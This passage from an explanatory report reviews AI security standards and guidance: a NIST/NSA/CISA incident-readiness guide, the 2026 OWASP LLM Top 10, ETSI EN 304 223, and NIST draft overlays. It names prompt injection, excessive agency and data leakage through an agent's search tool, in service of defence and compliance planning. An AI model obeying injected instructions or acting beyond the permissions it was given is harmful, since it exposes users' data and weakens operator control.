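NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. One is to verify containment before an agent resumes work, as the retest does here. The document is mainly for laboratories that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. It defines an incident as an action that neither the operator nor an attacker directed,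 so strictly speaking it excludes prompt injection. The practices are still a sensible outline for a response plan.

### What the standards ask for

OWASP published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks on 4 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than it needs. Unbounded consumption has moved up from tenth to sixth. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that security teams use the list as a checklist for planning tests. With it, the example company would have remembered to test costs and retrieved documents as well as prompts.

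The order is a poor guide to how often attacks happen. According to TechFeed, practitioners' votes made up about 75 percent of the ranking, and data from 7,714 incidents made up the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection ranked first although relatively few recorded incidents involved it. The low count may mean that attacks are rare or that companies without good logs don't notice them. TechFeed also describes the project's main design rule, which is to contain the damage from a compromised model rather than try to build a model that nobody can fool.

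The European standards body ETSI (2025) published TS 104 223 in April, with 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions. In December it became a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard requires operators to test a system before deployment, log actions, and give the system only the permissions it needs. They must also create, test and maintain plans for incidents and recovery. The standard recommends but does not require independent testers and new security tests after major updates. It sets no maximum attack success rate or false-positive rate. In January 2026, Wired-Gov reported that the specification for assessing conformity was still in development.

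NIST's guidance for this kind of system is mostly unfinished. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a NIST project to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to language-model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. (An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence".) As of October, NIST was still developing these overlays. Its latest final taxonomy of attacks dates from March 2025. The draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), focuses on attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). A taxonomy gives testers and vendors a shared vocabulary but doesn't specify which controls a company should install.

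A company can meet every ETSI requirement described here and still be easy to attack. It could test against a fixed set of attacks before deployment, since ETSI doesn't require adaptive tests, and then log later attacks thoroughly without stopping them. The example company could have complied fully and still leaked addresses through its parcel search. ETSI recommends new tests after a major update, but that recommendation would have applied only if the developers considered adding a search tool a major update.
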